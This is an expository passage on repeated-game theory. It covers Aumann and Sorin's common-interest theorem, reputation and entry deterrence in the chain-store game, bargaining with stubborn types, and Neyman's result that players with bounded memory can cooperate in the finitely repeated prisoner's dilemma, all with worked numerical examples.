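Aumann and Sorin complained that in the 1982 theorem tit-for-tat is "the input to the theorem as well as the output". They thought a stronger result would start with a broad mixture of strategies and show that rational players pick out the cooperative ones. They cited Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem as further evidence that the 1982 result does not derive cooperation from the players' reasoning alone.

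Their own theorem, from 1989, comes closer to this, but for a different class of games. A game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. This is a simple case, with ROW's payoff first in each cell:

| | COL plays A | COL plays B |
|---|---|---|
| ROW plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| ROW plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players have no conflict here, yet both playing B is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone. Aumann and Sorin showed that long repetition leads to the better outcome if each player thinks there is a small probability that the other is an automaton, a player who follows a fixed strategy. Under their conditions, the game has equilibria in which nobody randomises. The average payoffs in all such equilibria approach the best outcome, here 2 each, as the game gets longer and automata get rarer.

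The theorem has six conditions. The game must have two players with common interests, they must play it repeatedly, and each must allow for the other being an automaton. The automata must all have bounded recall, they must include every strategy that always makes the same move, and the players must not randomise.

Repetition lets one player teach the other something, which is impossible in a game played once. Repetition alone is not enough, because if each player expects the other to play B in every round, neither has a reason to play anything else. The possibility that a player is an automaton gives them a reason. Suppose that always playing B is an equilibrium, and ROW starts playing A instead. COL knows that a rational ROW would not do this, so she concludes that he is an automaton and tries to find out which kind. When she finds that he always plays A, she plays A too, and both get 2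 a round. ROW gains by deviating, so always playing B cannot be an equilibrium.

The argument works only if COL thinks ROW might be a player who always plays A, since otherwise ROW would have nobody to imitate. The automata must therefore include every constant strategy. They may also include many others, and nobody has to single out tit-for-tat in advance.

The theorem can fail when players randomise, even in a game where each player gets 1 if both play A and 0 otherwise. Aumann and Sorin construct an equilibrium in which each player chooses between A and B in the first round with nearly equal probabilities. If their moves match, they play A from then on. If only ROW chose A, COL has to play B for half the game before switching to A, because a rational ROW would respond to an earlier switch by playing B until the end. She could switch early in case he is an automaton that always plays A,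 but the chance is too small to justify the risk. The average payoff is about 0.75, and similar equilibria produce any average between 0 and 1.

### Why a long memory discourages exploration

A player who tests an unknown automaton needs to know that her tests will do no lasting harm, and bounded recall guarantees this. If the automaton remembers only her last three moves, and she has two moves to choose from, it can respond to only eight sequences. She can try them all and see every response within 25 rounds. She can then play the best reply to what she has found, because the tests stop affecting the automaton's moves after three more rounds. In a game of thousands of rounds, 25 rounds of testing have almost no effect on her average payoff.

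Aumann and Sorin give an example of what happens when an automaton can keep punishing the other player for a past move. In the example's payoff matrix, the two players' payoffs are equal to each other in every cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players always choose Middle and get 2 a round. ROW would like to move them to Top and Left, where they would get 3, so he considers playing Top until COL responds with Left. But COL knows of two automata that begin with Top. The first always plays Top. The second plays Top until she chooses Left, and then plays Bottom forever, which leaves her with 0 whatever she does. If she stays with Middle, she gets 1 a round from either of them. In a long game, Left is therefore worth trying only if the chance that she faces the first automaton is at least about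 one in three. If the chance is lower, ROW foresees that playing Top would reduce his payoff from 2 to 1, so he doesn't try it, and both stay at 2 for nearly the whole game.

The vindictive automaton is very simple, because it only has to remember whether COL has ever played Left. Theorists at first conjectured that limiting the automata's complexity would be enough for the theorem, but an automaton needs only two internal states to never forgive. Grim trigger is just as simple and unforgiving, and the crazy players in the one-in-ten game never forgive either.

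Aumann and Sorin count only memory of the other player's moves, because a player who also remembers their own moves can punish forever with just one round of memory, by following the rule "punish if I punished last time". The theorem fails for three or more players for a similar reason, since any two of them can use each other's moves to remember to keep punishing a third. A player who can consult the full history, such as a language model whose prompt contains every earlier round, might not meet the theorem's condition on memory.

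Aumann and Sorin conclude that rational players are less likely to cooperate in a culture where irrational people have long memories. They also expect the effect to reinforce itself, because rational players imitate the irrational ones around them. In a forgetful population, rational players act forgetful too, which gives everyone more reason to expect forgetfulness.

### Why the theorem leaves out the prisoner's dilemma

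In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, which is the other's worst outcome. It is therefore not a game of common interests, so Aumann and Sorin's theorem does not apply to it, even though the theorem is about cooperation.

The proof fails at the step where one player imitates a constant automaton. In a game of common interests, a player who always makes the good move gives the other a reason to make it too, but in the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating gives the other player a reason to defect. To make cooperation worthwhile, a player has to respond to what the other does, as tit-for-tat does, and such a rule has to be likely enough to be worth imitating.

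Conflicting interests can also leave the game without any equilibrium in which the players don't randomise. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but disagree about where. One meeting place gives ROW a payoff of 2 and COL a payoff of 1, and the other reverses these payoffs. Suppose the possible automata all have bounded recall and include every one that remembers no more than the previous round. Either player could then imitate an automaton that always insists on its favourite place, and the other would have to give in, but they can't both succeed. Aumann and Sorin conjectured, "with some trepidation", that this failure occurs, for suitable lengths of recall, in every game where no outcome is at least as good for both players as all the others. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. If they are right, its only equilibria under these conditions involve randomising, and the theorem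 doesn't apply to those even when interests coincide.

### Whether some types are more plausible than others

Fudenberg and Maskin thought models of this kind could still be useful despite their theorem. They suggested that one could argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how believable its commitment type is. The one-in-ten player is not very believable, because he has to keep count of the rounds and punishes unexpected cooperation as severely as cheating. Tit-for-tat is short, familiar and easy to recognise, and it won Axelrod's tournament, so it is reasonable to expect more players to follow it.

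This is a good reply, but it makes the prediction of cooperation depend on facts about the people or programs a player is likely to meet, which the theory of the game cannot supply. The test also gives less clear answers for other rules. Grim trigger, for example, is as simple as tit-for-tat, and a habit of exploiting anyone who puts up with it is easy enough to imagine. In both the 1982 model and Fudenberg and Maskin's, each opponent has only one possible irrational rule, so neither theorem settles what happens when an opponent might be following any of several rules that reward different behaviour.

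Another way to narrow the choice of types would be to derive them from something more basic, such as doubts about the other player's stage-game payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that a rational "twin" with suitable beliefs can replace any commitment type. This makes the types less crazy but doesn't show which ones to expect, because the method works for every plan and provides a twin for the one-in-ten player as readily as for the tit-for-tat player. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their models are as sensitive to the choice of types as the older ones.

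Restrictions on the payoffs would exclude some types. For instance, some commitment types may have no twin if everyone knows that cooperating is never a player's best move in a single round. Requiring players to know their own payoffs might exclude others, though Weinstein and Yildiz leave open which plans would remain possible.

Observing play is unlikely to reveal whether a player is committed to a rule or merely has unusual beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) prove in their *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* that the two kinds of model can produce almost identical distributions of outcomes. If the total probability of commitment types is 0.1, a model with unusual beliefs instead can match the original in all but about one game in 900 while raising the probability of unusual players only to 0.101. A researcher with a limited sample couldn't tell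 the two models apart, but she could still observe which rules players seem to follow, which is what she needs to predict cooperation.

The choice of types matters much less when a patient player faces a succession of opponents who each play only once. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that such a player can secure about as much as he would get by publicly committing to his best fixed move, provided that his opponents think he might be a type who always makes it. This holds even if they think many other types are possible, including vindictive ones, because an opponent who plays only once cannot be punished later. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains that adding a commitment type in this setting narrows the range of equilibria that the folk theorem allows, and in some games leaves only those that give the patient player his highest equilibrium payoff. This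 does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent who plays only once defects whatever she believes, and the patient player's best fixed move is also to defect.

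## How the same mechanism rewards aggression and stubbornness

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, who together proved the 1982 prisoner's dilemma theorem, also worked in pairs that year on price wars. An established firm sometimes answers a newcomer with a price war that loses money for both. The war makes no sense on its own, but it may discourage the next newcomer. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a rational player gains by imitating an irrational one, but here the imitation works by frightening potential competitors.

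### The chain-store paradox

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the problem in 1978. A chain store, the incumbent, has branches in a known number of towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor enters, the incumbent either fights or yields and shares the market. Each competitor sees all that happened in the earlier towns.

The payoffs below follow Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). The entrant's gain from unopposed entry, e, lies between 0 and 1. The incumbent's payoff when the entrant stays out can be any number above 1, and the example uses 2.

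| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent yields | e (0.5) | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | e − 1 (−0.5) | −1 |

Backward induction applies here too. In the last town, the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting and has no later competitor to deter, so it yields. Fighting in the second-to-last town would therefore deter no one, so the incumbent yields there as well, and so on back to the first town. With 100 towns, all 100 competitors enter and the incumbent gets 0, although it would have collected 200 if they had all stayed away. Selten thought well-informed players would not behave this way and called the result a paradox.

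### How a slight doubt keeps entrants out

Kreps and Wilson add a small probability q that the incumbent is tough, meaning that in any single market it earns more by fighting an entrant than by yielding. Otherwise the incumbent is ordinary and has the payoffs in the table. The incumbent knows which type it is, but the entrants know only its reputation for toughness.

An entrant gets e if the incumbent yields and e − 1 if it fights, so entering is worth e minus the probability of a fight. The entrant therefore stays out when that probability is above e. In the last market only a tough incumbent fights, so the last entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above e.

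With two markets left, an ordinary incumbent also has a reason to fight, because a fight costs 1 and keeping the last entrant out is worth 2. If its reputation is already above e, it is certain to fight, since yielding would reveal that it is ordinary. If its reputation p is below e, neither always fighting nor never fighting can be an equilibrium. If ordinary incumbents always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway, so the incumbent would lose money by fighting. If they never fought, a single fight would convince the last entrant that the incumbent was tough, so fighting would be profitable.

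So the incumbent randomises, fighting just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly e. By Bayes' rule, its reputation after a fight is p divided by the probability of a fight, so that probability must be p/e. The entrant stays out if p/e is above e, that is, if p is above e².

With three markets left, a fight has to raise the incumbent's reputation to e², and the same step gives a threshold of e³. In general, when n markets are left, counting the present one, the entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above eⁿ. (An incumbent whose reputation stands exactly at the next threshold leaves the next entrant indifferent. That entrant stays out half the time in this example, which makes the reputation worth 1, just what the fight cost.)

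With e = 0.5, the threshold halves with every extra market. The table shows the result for a game of 100 markets.

| Initial chance that the incumbent is tough | Entrants stay out while at least this many markets remain | Markets without entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 97 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 81 |

If one incumbent in a thousand is tough, an ordinary incumbent can expect to earn 182 from a game that would bring it 0 if everyone were sure of its type. If tough incumbents were a thousand times rarer, it would lose only ten more markets. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the theorem's loose upper bound on the number of closing rounds with defection grew in proportion to 1/q.

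No competitor enters the first 91 markets, so there are no fights. An observer could not tell from the record that a threat was keeping competitors out. With nine markets left and the incumbent's reputation at 0.001, the probability of a fight is only about 0.26, so the next competitor enters. About three times in four the incumbent yields, and every remaining competitor enters too. If it fights, its reputation rises nearly fourfold and the next competitor hesitates to enter.

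Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached the same conclusion in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. A firm facing several potential entrants may be rational to fight the early ones at a loss, because its reputation then deters the others. Their models allow a continuum of incumbent types, so the result doesn't depend on there being only two.

The solution depends on what entrants would conclude from an unexpected move. Kreps and Wilson assume that if an incumbent yields when both kinds were certain to fight, entrants take this as proof that it is ordinary. They also describe a perverse equilibrium of a two-market game, with q at two thirds, in which even a tough incumbent yields to the first entrant because the second would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. They exclude such cases by requiring that a fight never lowers the incumbent's reputation, which leaves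 essentially only the pattern of play above. They admit that their model makes reputation fragile, since yielding once destroys it, and that this fragility is part of what makes it so powerful.

Still, the tough incumbent is easier to imagine than the tit-for-tat player, so on this comparison deterrence rests on more ordinary assumptions than cooperation does. The incumbent needs no special rule. It enjoys fighting, so it fights even in the last market, whatever it expects to come next, and that is enough to stop the unravelling.

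Patience matters in both. A fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 now and can raise it by at most 2 in each later market. If the incumbent values each market less than a third as much as the one before, even an endless run of markets without entry wouldn't make up for a single fight, so an ordinary incumbent yields to the first entrant.

### What a patient player can secure

The chain-store result concerns one game, but *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more general bound for a patient player facing a succession of one-time opponents. The bound holds for any simultaneous-move stage game and in every Nash equilibrium, as long as the opponents see all earlier play. The patient player's Stackelberg move is the fixed move he would most like to commit to publicly. A small chance that he is a type who always makes this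 move guarantees him nearly the payoff he would get from that commitment.

The proof, set out in Manea's (2016) lecture notes *Reputation*, doesn't require solving for the equilibrium. Opponents choose their best reply to the Stackelberg move whenever they think it likely enough. Suppose the player makes that move every time. Whenever an opponent thought it too unlikely, later opponents see that the player made it anyway, and the player's reputation, which is the probability they assign to the player being committed to that move, rises by at least a fixed factor. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen only a limited number of times, and the limit does not depend on how patient the player is.

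In the chain-store game, that number can be small even though the players move in turn. An entrant comes in only if the probability of a fight is at most 0.5, so each fight at least doubles the incumbent's reputation. Nine doublings take it from 0.001 to 0.512, and a tenth is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. An incumbent that always fights will therefore meet at most nine entrants, whatever other types the entrants consider possible. If all nine came at the start, its average payoff per market would be δ⁹ × 2 − (1 − δ⁹), where δ is the discount factor. That is 1.74 for δ = 0.99 and 1.97 for δ = 0.999, compared with 2 for an incumbent publicly committed to fighting.

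The same bound can reward honesty as well as harshness. Suppose a seller chooses between good and poor quality while each customer chooses between an expensive version and a cheap one. The seller earns 2 from an expensive sale if the quality is good and 3 if it is poor, and earns 0 or 1 respectively from a cheap sale. Poor quality always pays better in a single sale, so customers who are sure the seller cares only about profit buy the cheap version, and the seller gets 1. But if customers would buy the expensive version from a seller they trusted, the seller's Stackelberg move is good quality, which earns 2. A small chance that the seller is honest by nature then guarantees a patient seller nearly that much. The guarantee depends on what the long-lived player would most like to be known for, and the opponents' interests matter only through their best replies.

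A harsh reputation is in one respect easier to keep. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same. As long as nobody enters the market, an incumbent that would fight looks like one that would yield, but this does not hurt the incumbent, which wants to be left alone. A seller who wants to be known for honesty is worse off if customers can leave before seeing the goods, because distrustful customers then never see the evidence that would change their minds.

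### When both sides have a reputation to protect

So far only one player has had a reputation to defend, and the others have given way. Kreps and Wilson also studied an incumbent that meets the same rival repeatedly. Here the rival may be tough too, meaning that it prefers to enter even if it has to fight. An ordinary rival then has a reason to keep entering, hoping the incumbent will think it is tough and yield. The incumbent has the same reason to keep fighting. The two are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

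Their formulas for a continuous-time version imply that, with the payoffs above and if each firm has a 1 per cent chance of being tough, the rival backs down at once nine times in ten. Otherwise a price war begins, which can last for 99 per cent of the game, and half of these wars last for more than a third of it. Both firms lose money throughout, and the losses come almost entirely from ordinary firms pretending to be tough.

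If the incumbent instead faces a series of similar rivals who each play only once, this kind of war does not develop. A rival with no later rounds has little to gain from pretending, so an ordinary one nearly always stays out at the start. Kreps and Wilson conclude that the game of chicken requires each side to be unsure about the other and to have something to gain from being misjudged.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give way

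The same contest appears in bargaining. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, consider two players dividing a pie. Each is stubborn with a small probability. A stubborn player always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand.

Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, the intermediate offers that rational players could make stop mattering. Roger Myerson had already shown that if one bargainer is known to be rational and the other may be stubborn, the first gives in almost immediately. A flexible offer reveals that the player making it is rational, so it amounts to giving in. The bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds to its demand and waits for the other to concede. When offers are frequent, it makes no difference who makes the first one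 or how often each side speaks.

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of a pie worth 1, each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is stubborn, and both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A player who concedes gets the remaining 0.4, so a player who delays conceding loses 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, per unit of time. The only reason to wait is that the other side may concede first, which would bring an extra 0.2. This offsets the loss if the other side concedes at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Nobody would want to concede if the rate were higher, or to wait if it were lower. In equilibrium each side therefore concedes at a rate of 0.2, at a moment the other cannot predict.

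The longer a player holds out, the more likely that player seems to be stubborn. The probability rises from 1 per cent at the start to 7 per cent after 10 units of time and 55 per cent after 20. It reaches 100 per cent after 23 units (the natural logarithm of 100, divided by 0.2), because any rational player would have conceded by then. Most contests end much sooner, after 2.5 units on average.

Conceding at once is one of each player's best plans, and it yields 0.4. All the best plans are worth the same, so a rational player can expect only 0.4 from the contest. Each could have had 0.5 by splitting the pie evenly. They lose a fifth of the pie to delay, even though in 98 per cent of cases neither is stubborn.

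Making stubbornness rarer does not help. If its probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the rate of concession is still 0.2, the average contest still lasts 2.5 units, and each rational player still expects 0.4. Only the longest possible contest changes, doubling to 46 units, because a player who starts with a weaker reputation needs more time to build it to the same level.

People seem to bargain this way. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) added obstinate types to a laboratory version of the model and found that subjects imitated them.

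### Why moderate demands shorten the contest

The symmetric example is a special case. Suppose instead that one side's stubborn type demands only 0.5, while the other's still demands 0.6. The greedier player would now get 0.5 by conceding, rather than 0.4, so the moderate player has to concede faster to make waiting worthwhile. The moderate player concedes at a rate of 0.5 and the greedier one at 0.4. The faster a rational player would concede, the sooner a player who hasn't conceded looks stubborn. The greedier player would therefore be certain that the moderate one is stubborn after 9.2 units of time, while the moderate player would need 11.5 to be certain about the greedier one.

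In equilibrium, both players' reputations for stubbornness must reach certainty at the same moment, because a player who is sure of facing a stubborn opponent gives in immediately. The greedier player's reputation would otherwise lag behind, so that player concedes at the start with some probability. Holding out after that is then stronger evidence of stubbornness.

| | Both demand 0.6 | 0.6 against 0.5, 1% chance each | 0.6 against 0.5, one-in-a-million chance each |
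|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the greedier player concedes at once | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Expected payoff of the greedier player | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff of the moderate player | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Lost to delay | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

By asking for less, the moderate player gets more than in the symmetric contest, and as stubbornness becomes rarer, the loss from delay nearly disappears. Abreu and Gul prove more generally that if each side may be any of a rich set of stubborn types, rational players imitate types whose demands are almost compatible, and delay vanishes as the probability of stubbornness approaches zero. In that limit, each player's share depends only on relative patience. Equally patient players get half each, and a player who discounts at twice the other's rate gets a third. Delay vanishes even when only a few demands are possible, except where the two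 sides' demands and discount rates balance exactly, as they did when both demanded 0.6.

The theorem describes the limit as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, and two nearly balanced sides approach that limit very slowly. If one demands 0.6 and the other 0.59, then even with a one-in-a-million chance of stubbornness, the greedier player concedes at once only 29 per cent of the time. Rivals of similar strength who are each known for one ambitious demand can therefore still expect a long contest. To avoid it, they need a more moderate position that a stubborn player might plausibly hold, so that a rational player can adopt it without appearing to give in.

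### Which features decide between cooperation and conflict

A player gains by imitating either commitment type, tit-for-tat or the tough incumbent, but the effect on the other players depends on their best reply to that type. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for most of the game, which gives the other player about 1 a round instead of 0. An entrant's best reply to a tough incumbent is to stay out, so the entrant gets 0 instead of 0.5.

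The outcome also depends on how many players can gain from being misjudged. If only one can, a harsh reputation leads opponents to submit, and open fighting is rare until near the end. If both can, the outcome depends on whether both can get what they pretend to insist on. Two players who both imitate tit-for-tat cooperate, but two firms that claim the same market, or two bargainers whose demands add up to more than the amount available, have to hold out until one gives in.

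The choice of type matters here as much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kreps and Wilson suspected in 1982 that an analyst could obtain any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and Fudenberg and Maskin later confirmed this for repeated games. On how to choose that doubt, Kreps and Wilson wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". If two bargainers suspect each other of insisting on exactly half the pie, both can imitate that type and agree at once. If they suspect each other of insisting on 0.6, they lose a fifth of the pie, even if the chance of meeting a stubborn player is 1 per cent in both cases.

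## How limited memory makes cooperation an equilibrium

In the reputation models, cooperation depends on the players' doubts about each other. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that it can arise without such doubts in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Both of his players maximise their payoffs exactly and know everything about the game and each other. He changed only how complex their strategies may be.

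A limit of this kind is realistic. Neyman points out in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, that just writing down the number of strategies for a 100-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

### Strategies as machines

Neyman measures the complexity of a strategy by the size of the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. An automaton has four parts:

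- a finite set of internal states
- a starting state
- an action rule, which gives the machine's move in each state
- a transition rule, which gives its next state, depending on its present state and the other player's move

A machine's size is its number of states. Its only memory is its current state, so it cannot distinguish between two histories that lead to the same state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states.

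| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in a single table entry. Tit-for-tat returns to state 1 when the other player cooperates again, and grim trigger never does. There are only 64 ways to fill in a two-state table, so a player limited to two states has few strategies to compare.

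Each player picks a machine before the first round, at random if he or she likes, and the machine then plays the whole game.

### Why a last-round defection takes N states

Against grim trigger, a player with no limits would cooperate for N − 1 rounds and defect in the last, when grim trigger can no longer respond. A machine needs N states to do this.

To see why, take N = 100 and a machine that cooperates with grim trigger until round 100, then defects. Grim trigger cooperates in every round, so the machine always receives the same input, and its next state depends only on its present one. If it were in the same state in rounds 20 and 30, say, it would repeat the same ten-round loop until the end and make the same move in round 100 as in round 90. But it cooperates in round 90 and defects in round 100. The same argument rules out any other repeated state, so the machine needs at least 100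 states. A hundred are enough, because it can move to a new state after each round and defect only in the last one. By the same reasoning, a machine needs at least t states to defect for the first time in round t.

Suppose that neither player's machine in the running example can have more than 99 states. If both players use grim trigger, each gets 100. If one player switches to a machine that first defects in round t, that player gets t − 1 from the earlier rounds, 1.5 in round t and at most 0 after that. With 99 states, the best choice of t is 99, which gives 98 + 1.5 = 99.5. This is less than 100, so it is an equilibrium for both to use grim trigger, and the players cooperate in all 100 rounds, including the last.

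Backward induction fails here at its first step, the claim that both players will defect in round 100 whatever has happened before. Against an opponent who keeps cooperating, a machine with 99 states can defect in round 100 only if it has also defected earlier, and by then it has lost more than it can gain by defecting in round 100. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes a similar point about the later steps, which assume intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out.

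If the temptation a is larger than 2, the limit has to be tighter. With N = 100 and a = 3, a 99-state machine that defects in round 99 gets 98 + 3 = 101, more than the 100 it would get by always cooperating. In general, a first defection in round t earns t − 1 + a, so mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium as long as neither player has more than N + 1 − a states. For N = 100, the limit is 98 states when a = 3 and 91 when a = 10. Aaronson gives the condition as fewer than N states, which is correct for his payoffs because they also amount to a = 1.5.

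Tit-for-tat would work as well as grim trigger in the running example. A player who defects against it and then returns to cooperation loses more than they gain, as in the 1982 model, and a player who defects until the end gains only if they start in the last round.

### When only one player has a limited memory

Suppose COL can count as far as she likes but ROW has at most 97 states. COL cooperates through round 99 and defects in round 100, but if ROW defects first, she defects from then on. ROW uses grim trigger. COL gets 99 + 1.5 = 100.5, the most anyone can get against grim trigger. ROW gets 99 − 1 = 98, because COL exploits him in the last round. He knows this will happen, but to defect first he would have to do so by round 97, which would give him only 97.5.

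So one limited player is enough for 99 rounds of cooperation, though that player ends up with the lower payoff. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes the same pattern when using memory reduces only one player's payoff. That player plays tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects.

With 98 states, ROW could get 98.5 by defecting in round 98, so the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. More memory can therefore leave a player worse off once the other player takes the extra memory into account.

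### Committing to a machine in advance

These equilibria assume that a player cannot switch machines during the game. A player who could pause before round 100, check the score and choose again would defect. So the memory limit has to apply to everything the player does in the game, including any decision to switch machines.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) derives cooperation from a related restriction, in which a player must follow grim trigger with the same probability after every history. A player who wants to defect more often must do so equally in all rounds and cannot save the defection for the end. Defecting in a randomly chosen round gains a − 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round, of which there are (N − 1)/2 on average. Full cooperation is therefore stable when N − 1 is at least 2(a − 1). Two rounds are enough in the running example, and five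 are needed when a = 3. Players in this model cooperate because they cannot make their behaviour depend on the round, even though the model does not limit their number of states.

### Machines with states to spare

A limit of 99 states is severe. Almost any computer can count to 100, since seven bits of memory can take 128 values. Neyman's 1985 theorem is more surprising because it also covers machines with many times more states than they need to count to N.

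With that much memory, mutual grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium, and players can cooperate in equilibrium only if they randomise. If neither player randomises, the whole sequence of moves is known in advance, and a machine with N states can play any fixed sequence of N moves. The last player due to cooperate can therefore do better with a machine that makes her planned moves before that round and defects from then on.

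By the theorem, for any whole number k, every sufficiently long game of N rounds has an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation, as long as both machines have between N^(1/k) and N^k states. If 10,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply with k = 4, the machines can have anywhere from ten to ten thousand trillion states, and there is an equilibrium in which each player averages at least 0.75 a round. A larger k allows a wider range of sizes and brings the payoffs closer to 1, but may require a longer game.

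### Filling up the other player's memory

The trick is to give the players so much to remember that they have no states left for counting. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality*, used it to strengthen Neyman's theorem. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, outlines their construction:

1. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves of a fixed length, called a business card.
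2. The players spend the same number of rounds evening out the scores.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They recite the two cards in combined form, then go back to step 3.

If either player departs from this pattern or gets the recital wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game.

Without step 2, a card with more defections would earn more, so nobody would choose cards at random. Each player can even out the scores by playing the opposite of every move on their card. In the running example, a cooperation and the matching defection then earn a combined 0.75 on average against a random card, whichever comes first. In the recital, the players could cooperate wherever the two cards agree and defect wherever they differ. Both then make the same moves, so neither exploits the other, and neither can recite correctly without remembering the other's card.

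Take a game of about 10,000 rounds with cards of ten moves, in which each cycle of cooperation and recital lasts 1,000 rounds. There are 1,024 possible cards. A machine needs a different state for each card, or it would give the same recital after two different cards. It also needs a different state for each of the 1,000 rounds in the cycle, or it would recite at the wrong time. This takes about a million states, so if the limit is also a million, an honest machine only just fits. The exchange and the recitals take few rounds, so each player still averages about 0.99.

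An honest machine goes through the same 1,000 states in every cycle, so it can't distinguish the tenth cycle from the first. To defect in the last round after one particular card, a player needs about 10,000 states for that card instead of 1,000, and she can free the extra 9,000 only by dropping nine other cards from her machine. She has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting the card she prepared for, which gains her 0.5. She has a 9 in 1,024 chance of meeting a card that her machine can no longer recite, and then she loses about 9,000 because the other player defects from the first recital until the end. Her expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.0005, and her expected loss is about 79.

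The cards must be random for this to work. If ROW always showed the same card, COL could build the correct recital into her machine and use the remaining states to count.

Such an equilibrium looks little like the way people or firms cooperate, and it depends on every move being made without error. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation achieved by "exhausting" the machine in this way would collapse under noise. In the example above, if one move in a thousand went wrong, only about one cycle in seven would be free of errors, and a single error sets off defection until the end. The theorem is better read as showing that machines with enough states to count can still cooperate in equilibrium than as describing how cooperation comes about.

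The result also takes the memory limit as given. *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a student presentation by Yue and Mengrui, calls the result fragile because a player could get a higher payoff with a larger automaton. Defecting in the last round gains only 0.5 in the running example, but a player who could add states freely would do it.

### How large the machines can be

Each extra move doubles the number of possible cards, so a modest increase in their length uses up an enormous number of states. If the players in the example had a billion states instead of a million, they would need cards of 20 moves instead of ten, and with a trillion states they would need 30. Even with 10 to the power 100 states, about 320 moves would be enough in a game of 10,000 rounds.

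The method stops working when the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game. The cards then have to lengthen in proportion to the game, so exchanging and reciting them takes up a fixed share of the rounds. If that share is large, few rounds are left for cooperation.

*Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) describes a result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3. They proved that a long enough game of n rounds has an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε, if at least one player has fewer than 2ᶜⁿ states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)). For an average above 2.9, c is 1/132, so the limit is about 6 × 10²² states for a game of 10,000 rounds but only about 190 for 1,000 rounds. The simple counting argument allows many more states than this at 1,000 rounds, so the stronger theorem is useful only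 for very long games.

They also proved that if both machines have at least 2 to the power n − 1 states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Neyman's survey gives the more general result that, in any game, exponentially large machines have the same equilibrium payoffs as players with no limits. That leaves a wide gap between the sizes known to allow cooperation and the sizes known to rule it out.

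For 100 rounds, an automaton with 2 to the power 99 states, or about 6 × 10²⁹, has only 99 bits of memory. That is just enough to record whether the other player cooperated or defected in each of the first 99 rounds, which a person could do with pencil and paper. The theorem for an average above 2.9 requires one player to have less than one bit of memory for every 132 rounds. So although the theorems allow for machines with huge numbers of states, they don't cover a game in which both players can keep a complete record and act on it in any way they like.

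Similar results hold for other kinds of machine. A perceptron is a simple neural network that adds up weighted inputs and chooses its move based on whether the total passes a threshold. It can play some strategies that a given automaton cannot, and vice versa. When one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium if the game is long enough and the machines are simple enough. This holds even if the automaton has more states than there are rounds. Two sufficiently simple perceptrons can also cooperate for most of the game.

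### Cooperation as one equilibrium among many

None of these theorems shows that players with limited memory will cooperate. Permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the limit on memory, because a machine that always defects needs only one state and is the best reply to itself. The 1982 tit-for-tat model gives a stronger prediction, because in a long enough game all its equilibria are mostly cooperative.

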